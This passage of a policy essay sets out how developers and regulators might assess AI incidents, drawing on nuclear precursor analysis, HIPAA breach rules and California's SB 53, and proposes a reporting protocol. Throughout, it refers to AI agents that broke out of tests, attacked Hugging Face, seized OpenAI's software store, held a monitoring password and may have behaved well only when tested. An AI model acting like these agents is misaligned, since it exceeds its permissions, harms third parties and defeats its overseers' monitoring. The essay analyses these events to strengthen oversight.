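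This dispute makes no difference for most events that an AI assessor deals with, because even an incident that killed 1,000 people would leave plenty of others to record it. The problem becomes serious when the catastrophe is human extinction. Assessors are then safer relying on evidence that doesn't depend on who survived, such as deliberate tests of the barriers.

A milder version affects ordinary records too. Companies that closed after a disaster no longer file reports, so near misses collected from companies still in business will make barriers look better than they generally are.

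### Asking how it could have gone worse

Survivors can still study the disasters that nearly happened. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) proposes a systematic way to do this. A downward counterfactual is a thought about how a past event could have turned out worse. Gordon Woo, who works on catastrophe risk for insurers, cites psychological research that nine out of ten thoughts about what might have been are about better outcomes.

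The search starts with a real event. An analyst thinks of a change that would have made the loss about 10% worse, then adds further changes until nobody can suggest another plausible one. Woo prefers to do this in a group, with each person adding a step in turn. The changes are usually to the event's timing, its location, the energy it released, or the decisions people made in response.

Timing alone can change how much harm an event causes. An earthquake in Nepal in April 2015 killed about 9,000 people. It struck around noon on a Saturday, when schools were closed and many villagers were outdoors, and it destroyed about 5,000 school buildings. Woo estimates a chance of about 20% that such an earthquake would have struck during classes, and thinks the deaths in schools might then have exceeded 25,000.

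Woo also argues that the method could have identified disasters that seemed unimaginable at the time. In 1999, researchers published evidence that an 1833 earthquake off Sumatra had been larger than previously thought. Most of its tsunami's energy had gone into the open ocean. An analyst could have imagined the same rupture about 1,000 kilometers northwest, in another part of the fault zone, and noted that the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system. That is close to what happened in December 2004, when 230,000 people died.

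The method's weakness is that there is no natural limit to the changes an analyst can imagine. Woo acknowledges that they can be combined in many thousands of ways, and restricts the search to the most plausible combinations. The examples also benefit from hindsight. Another example leads in four steps from a pilot's deliberate crash into the Atlantic in 1999 to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but an analyst in 1999 could have followed many other paths from that crash to disasters that never happened.

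One remedy is to require evidence for every step. Woo cites a 1994 plot to bring down an airliner over the Eiffel Tower as a precedent for the step in which the pilot flies into a skyscraper. The table applies this rule to the Hugging Face attack. Its probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier changes.

| Change for the worse | Evidence that it could have happened | Chance |
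|---|---|---|
| The agents are not interrupted on July 12 | Nobody has explained why they stopped | 0.5 |
| Hugging Face takes a week longer to lock them out | OpenAI missed several warnings about the same agents | 0.2 |
| Their proposed code change gets into a product | They proposed one, and it went no further | 0.05 |
| The faulty product disables hospitals, and many people die | None from this event | Unknown |

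The chance of the first three changes all happening is 0.005, or 1 in 200. The fourth may be possible, but the record of this attack contains no evidence of how likely it is, and a made-up number would reflect only what the group could imagine. It is better to leave the entry blank and find out whether any hospital depends on such a product.

The search is still useful when it produces no total. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* argues that thinking this way after a near miss can speed up safety decisions that people might otherwise put off. A developer that had worked through the table would have a reason to start checking proposed code changes for signs of AI tampering now, regardless of what number belongs in the last row.

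## How a developer and a regulator can agree

A developer and a regulator can study the same harmless event and reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. They may never agree on an estimate, but they can work out why theirs differ, which matters because each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy.

| What they disagree about | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether stolen passwords gave access to model weights | Logs, a second set of records, interviews |
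| Event tree | Whether a later AI model could use what the agents left behind | A list of every path, with a written reason for dropping any |
| Probabilities | How likely agents are to hide from monitors | New tests or structured estimates from experts; failing those, a range |
| Threshold | How large a rise in risk counts as material | A public decision made before the event |
| Incentives | Who loses money if the answer is yes | A change in who assesses, who must prove what, and what follows from a report |

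In an example with invented numbers, the developer puts the probability of catastrophe given a breakout at 2 in a million, and the regulator puts it at 60 in a million. They can replace the developer's assumptions with the regulator's one at a time.

| Change | Estimate, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Logs show that the agents held a password for the monitoring system, which triples the chance that nobody detects them | 6 |
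| The tree gains an equally likely path through a later AI model | 12 |
| Harmful aims are five times as likely on both paths | 60 |

If the agreed limit is 10 in a million, both sides reach the same verdict once they accept the logs and the extra path. They don't have to agree on how likely harmful aims are, which is the hardest of the three questions.

The threshold is a decision about how much danger to accept, so evidence cannot settle it. A developer should not set it alone, because the developer gets most of the benefit from a risky test while other people bear much of the danger. Incentives can also distort every other answer. A developer that expects a fine has a reason to interpret unclear logs as showing less danger, while a regulator has a reason to interpret them as showing more, since the public would blame it far more for missing a catastrophe than for a false alarm.

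### How nuclear regulators hear the other side

The NRC lets plant operators challenge a risk estimate before it becomes final. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008), analysts ask the operator for formal comments when the estimate for a precursor is above 1 in 10,000. For lower estimates, they respond to comments but don't request them.

The operator can correct the description of the event or point to a rescue measure that the analysts missed. It has to support the claim with documents such as diagrams, procedures and training records. The final report includes the agency's responses.

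NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event* (1994) shows what a regulator sends an operator for comment. In March 1993, a steam generator tube burst at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, and problems with radiation monitors and procedures delayed the diagnosis by an hour. The standard event trees did not cover this accident, so analysts built a new one. They sent the operator their analysis with 30 days to comment, and said their estimates might be too high because their models left out some newer equipment.

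The analysts also needed to estimate the chance that a crew would take too long to make a diagnosis, but they had only one observed time, an hour. They treated it as the median of a lognormal distribution and assumed that 5% of diagnoses would take more than 3.2 hours, which implies that about 2.5% would take more than four hours. AI analysts who have seen a monitoring team catch one breakout could make a similar estimate, and the developer could then challenge the median and the spread separately.

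The NRC uses a second procedure to rate failings that inspectors find. Its *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives each failing one of four colors, based on how much it raised the yearly frequency of core damage above the plant's baseline.

| Color | Increase per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | Above 1 and up to 10 in a million | Low |
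| Yellow | Above 10 and up to 100 in a million | Moderate |
| Red | Above 100 in a million | High |

An inspector screens the finding first. If it looks worse than Green, a panel of NRC officials must reach consensus on a preliminary color, according to NRC guidance from 2021. The operator can respond before the agency decides on a final color. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying a finding, using the best information available at the time.

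### A disputed finding in South Carolina

On November 2, 2022, workers at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant were running a 24-hour test of a backup diesel generator when a fuel pipe began to leak. They stopped the engine and found a crack that ran 140 degrees around the pipe. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023) lists similar failures in 2003, 2014 and 2020. The operator, Dominion Energy, had replaced the broken parts without correcting the underlying weakness.

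NRC analysts assumed the plant was exposed to the fault for 162 days. In the most dangerous accident paths, a fire cut off the normal outside power, the other generator was unavailable, and the crew could not restore power from another source or control a pump after the batteries ran down. On October 4, 2023, the agency told Dominion that the finding was preliminarily Yellow.

Dominion had 10 days to say whether it would respond. It could then argue its case at a public conference or in writing, normally within 40 days. If it did neither, it would lose its right to appeal. The conference would deal with how serious the finding was, but not necessarily with what caused the crack or how Dominion had repaired it.

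The NRC scheduled the conference for November 13. On December 28, it announced that it had lowered the finding to White after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency, according to Newsday (2023). The NRC still found that Dominion had failed to make necessary maintenance or design changes.

Six hours was much less than the 24 that the generator was supposed to last, but it could still greatly help a crew trying to restore power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crew would fail 30% of the time if the generator stopped at once and 8% of the time if it ran for six hours first. An estimate of 20 in a million would then fall to about 5 in a million, which is enough to change the rating from Yellow to White.

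An operator that still disagrees with a final color has 30 days to appeal, and the NRC considers only appeals that meet its listed criteria. The agency makes the decision and doesn't need the operator to accept it. The two sides share the color scale, the analysis and a deadline for producing their evidence.

For AI, the process would need to be faster and cover more events. The V.C. Summer decision came 421 days after the failed test, and an AI developer might have replaced the model twice in that time. The Significance Determination Process also covers only faults caused by the operator's poor performance. A breakout might reveal a dangerous tendency that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and it would matter just as much. An AI procedure should therefore copy the scope of the precursor program, which has no such restriction.

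### Presuming that a breach counts

American health-privacy law sets a default for when the facts remain unclear. Under the Breach Notification Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital or insurer must generally presume that any improper use or disclosure of unsecured patient information is a notifiable breach. To avoid notifying patients, it must show a low probability that the information was compromised. Otherwise, it has up to 60 days to notify them from the day it knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence.

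The test under the HIPAA breach notification rule used to be whether an event posed a significant risk of harm. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced that test in 2013, partly because some organizations had read it as a higher bar than the department intended. SB 53's phrase about materially increased catastrophic risk could easily be read as too high a bar in the same way.

The organization must consider at least four factors, which fit a weight leak unevenly.

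| HIPAA factor | Equivalent for model weights | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| What the information was, and how easily someone could identify the patients | Which model it was, and whether the thief took a complete copy | Well |
| Who received or used it | Who has the file | Well in principle, but often nobody knows |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Whether the file left the developer's systems | Well, because so large a file may show up in network records |
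| How far the organization has reduced the risk | Whether the holder deleted every copy | Poorly, because a promise to delete proves little |

The factors leave out how much other available models already help, whether whoever has the weights can run them, and how long any advantage will last, so they can't replace an estimate of added risk. But they suit the earlier decision about whether to report, because the developer only has to determine whether someone got the weights, without assessing the risk of catastrophe.

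This approach can require reports of events that added little catastrophic risk. The 2024 leak of Mistral's old model Miqu is probably one example, and a rule modeled on HIPAA would require a report of it. The company would have to fill out a short form and an official would spend a few minutes on it, but failing to require a report of a dangerous leak could leave a state unaware that a criminal group has a frontier model.

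The presumption needs different wording for control failures, because they may involve no stolen information. A rule could require the developer to report any agent that goes outside its limits, unless the developer can show a low probability that the agent reached a system it had no permission to use. Missing logs would then count against the developer, which would give it a reason to keep good ones.

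### Weighing probability against magnitude

US securities law offers a way to define "material" for uncertain events. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had publicly denied holding merger talks. The Supreme Court held that whether the talks were material depended on how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one leak adds a 10 in a million chance of an attack that kills a million people, and another adds a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills 60. A test based on probability alone would rank the second leak a thousand times higher. Multiplying probability by deaths ranks the first leak higher, with 10 expected deaths compared to 0.6.

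Taken literally, though, the test sets no minimum probability. Somebody can always imagine a path from a trivial event to human extinction, and a large enough magnitude would make any such event material. An AI rule would need to set a minimum, or at least require evidence for each step of the path.

The test in securities law also depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor. A theft that endangers strangers might hardly affect a rich company's value, while a harmless but embarrassing breakout could lower its share price. Because the courts have set no numerical threshold, companies often learn whether they judged correctly only after someone sues.

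Under SB 53, a developer could still postpone reporting an event indefinitely by never deciding whether it must be reported. The Securities and Exchange Commission dealt with the same problem in a 2023 rule on cyberattacks. The rule gave public companies four business days to disclose an attack after deciding that it was material, and it required them to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

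### What reformers propose for AI

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report an event before anyone judges how much risk it raised. Even if nobody was hurt, companies would report thefts of model weights, losses of control, and events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed security failures. A company could send a brief notice at once and a full account after the emergency. Regulators could adjust the list of reportable events, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine next year. They could also demand more details after a serious incident.

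This approach removes the hardest estimate from the decision to report, but the decision still requires some judgment. Whether an event was "unexpected" depends on what the company expected, and the company could always claim it saw the event coming. Theft and unauthorized entry are better triggers because an outsider can check whether they happened.

OpenAI's requests in August were narrower. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

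That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer or regulator could apply it without estimating catastrophic risk. But it leaves out the attack of July 19, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. It also leaves out the theft of weights by a human and cases where agents switch off their developer's monitoring. Several of these events could matter more for catastrophic risk than the loss of another company's files.

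California's government went further in September 2026, when *Executive Order N-9-26* asked officials to study adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the list of reportable incidents. It also asked them to study placing independent verification organizations inside developers' laboratories, having those organizations check the developers' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" that the organizations would test regularly.

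The recommendations came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In the first table's terms, state standards address the threshold, independent testing addresses facts and incentives, and a shutdown power lets officials act while the probabilities are still in dispute. The announcement gives no wording for the wider reporting duty. If a new clause kept the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", the present problem would remain.

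The plan has a good chance of becoming law in some form. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Most of the praise quoted in the article comes from groups that already favored stricter oversight, and the article draws on the governor's press releases, so it is better evidence of political support than of whether the plan would work.

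A separate law, SB 813, already creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and the executive order requires officials to publish the application criteria by May 1, 2027. These organizations could settle many factual disputes by examining the evidence themselves, as the NRC's resident inspectors can examine a broken pump. Their independence will depend on who chooses and pays them, because a verifier that a developer can replace after an unwelcome finding has much the same incentives as the developer.

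The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the division of work behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while government bodies check their claims. It lists how to sort incident information among California's important early choices. Its list of contributors also shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on the report, one has joined Cal OES, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Disclosing such moves helps, but excluding everyone with ties to a developer or a regulator might leave few qualified people to assess an incident.

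Verifiers and investigators also need access. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would get access to the models, their training data and complete transcripts, and would interview staff. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. If the parties arrange this access before an incident, the developer can't bargain over its scope after learning what the records contain. OpenAI was able to bargain in this way with Wijk and colleagues.

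### Four objections

Cost is a fair concern, particularly for embedded verifiers and long investigations. The NRC matches effort to risk. For example, it stopped asking operators for formal comments on lower-scoring precursors, partly to save work for both sides. A state can also avoid duplicate reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent or stricter, according to the text published by CounselStack.

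Confidentiality is harder, because a detailed account of a breakout may help others repeat it. Cal OES already accepts reports through a confidential portal. But Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing companies' internal-use assessments, even with people better placed to act on them. A reasonable compromise is to give investigators everything, warn possible victims at once, and publish the verdict and the reasons for it after the developer has fixed the flaw.

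Officials could also receive too many trivial reports. Precise triggers prevent most of these, since an agent that cheats on a test without leaving its sandbox would not meet them. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents across the major developers, a manageable number for one office. Developers could report minor events to the government once a year, as HIPAA allows for breaches that affect fewer than 500 people. The NRC also lets inspectors drop an issue when it is unclear whether a rule applies and the issue would have very low significance even if it did.

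The most serious objection to reporting is that it penalizes the companies that look hardest for breakouts. Suppose company A has 10 breakouts and detects nine, while company B has 20 and detects two. B would look much safer in the public record. A regulator could correct for this by staging harmless drills. If A caught 90% of them and B caught 10%, dividing each company's count by its detection rate would give the true figures of 10 and 20. Real breakouts may be harder to catch than drills, in which case the corrected counts would be too low, but they would still be closer to the truth than the raw counts.

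Regulators should penalize a developer more for hiding an event than for having one. But reporting an event should not excuse negligence, or a company could leave its sandbox open and escape any penalty by filing a report. Arnold and Llerena would allow companies to combine and anonymize some reports. That would suit minor events, but an investigator of a serious one has to know whose model was involved.

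### A protocol on one page

The following protocol combines these procedures. Its deadlines and probabilities are illustrative, and a legislature or regulator would have to choose the real ones.

| Item | What the parties settle before any event |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission. An AI agent enters a system it has no permission to use, including the developer's own. An AI system disables, deceives or evades its monitors outside a test designed to elicit this. Nobody has to estimate risk first. |
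| Baseline | For what the event changed, the same world without it. For what it revealed, the developer's last filed estimate. Both sides also state the total risk. |
| Paths | The parties name a catastrophe and a period, such as an AI-caused incident that kills 1,000 people within two years. Either side can add a path, and removing one requires a written reason. |
| Evidence | Within 24 hours, the developer copies logs, transcripts, agents' messages and the model version to storage that its agents cannot reach. |
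| Assessor | The regulator picks an independent body from a standing list. A levy on all large developers pays for it, and its access is already in place. |
| Deadline | Notice within 72 hours of any employee learning of a trigger, basic facts within 30 days, a preliminary assessment within 60, comments within 90 and a decision by the regulator within 120. |
| Threshold | A rise of 10 in a million, whether the event caused or revealed it. If the estimates fall on both sides, the developer takes agreed precautions until new evidence settles the matter. |
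| Dissent | Each side publishes its estimate, its reasons and the finding that would change its mind. |

In a hypothetical leak, a contractor copies an unreleased model onto a portable drive. The trigger is clear, so the developer gives notice within 72 hours. Because the contractor claims to have deleted the file, the developer estimates a 2% chance that a capable misuser has it. The regulator estimates 20%. They agree that the weights would raise that misuser's yearly chance of causing the named catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The developer expects open-weight models to match the leaked model in three months, and the regulator expects it to take six.

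| | Developer's estimate, per million | Regulator's estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assessor examines the drive | 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 5 | 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.50 = 100 |
| After both accept a 10% chance | 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 25 | 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.50 = 50 |

The assessor finds that someone connected the drive to a second computer, which is now missing, and both sides settle on 10%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of two because they disagree about which open-weight models are good enough to count as substitutes. Both estimates are now above the threshold, so the disagreement doesn't affect the verdict, though it could affect how much the developer should spend on finding the computer.

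The events at OpenAI are a harder case. If the protocol had been in force, the parties could have disagreed from the start about whether the forbidden internet access that staff saw on May 26 was a trigger. The agents' takeover of Artifactory, the company's software store, clearly was one. Staff discovered it between July 4 and 6, so the regulator would have received notice by July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Notice might not have prevented the attack, but an official could have asked why the hacking tests had restarted on July 7. OpenAI would also have had to copy the agents' message board before rebuilding the service, because the rebuild erased it.

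The developer and regulator could also argue over the baseline. If OpenAI had already filed a high estimate of its agents' tendency to break out, it could say that the attack revealed little. The protocol allows that answer, but the company would then have to defend the high total risk it had accepted.

The developer and the regulator would probably still disagree about the probabilities. In the earlier invented example, someone who blamed badly configured tests put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 in a million, and someone who saw a general loss of control put it at 4,000 in a million. The threshold of 10 in a million falls between these estimates, so the precautions would apply while the assessor ran the tests with solvable tasks, which could help decide between the two explanations. Each side could agree in advance which result would change its estimate. Even then, the regulator could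 argue that the agents behaved well only because they recognized they were being tested.
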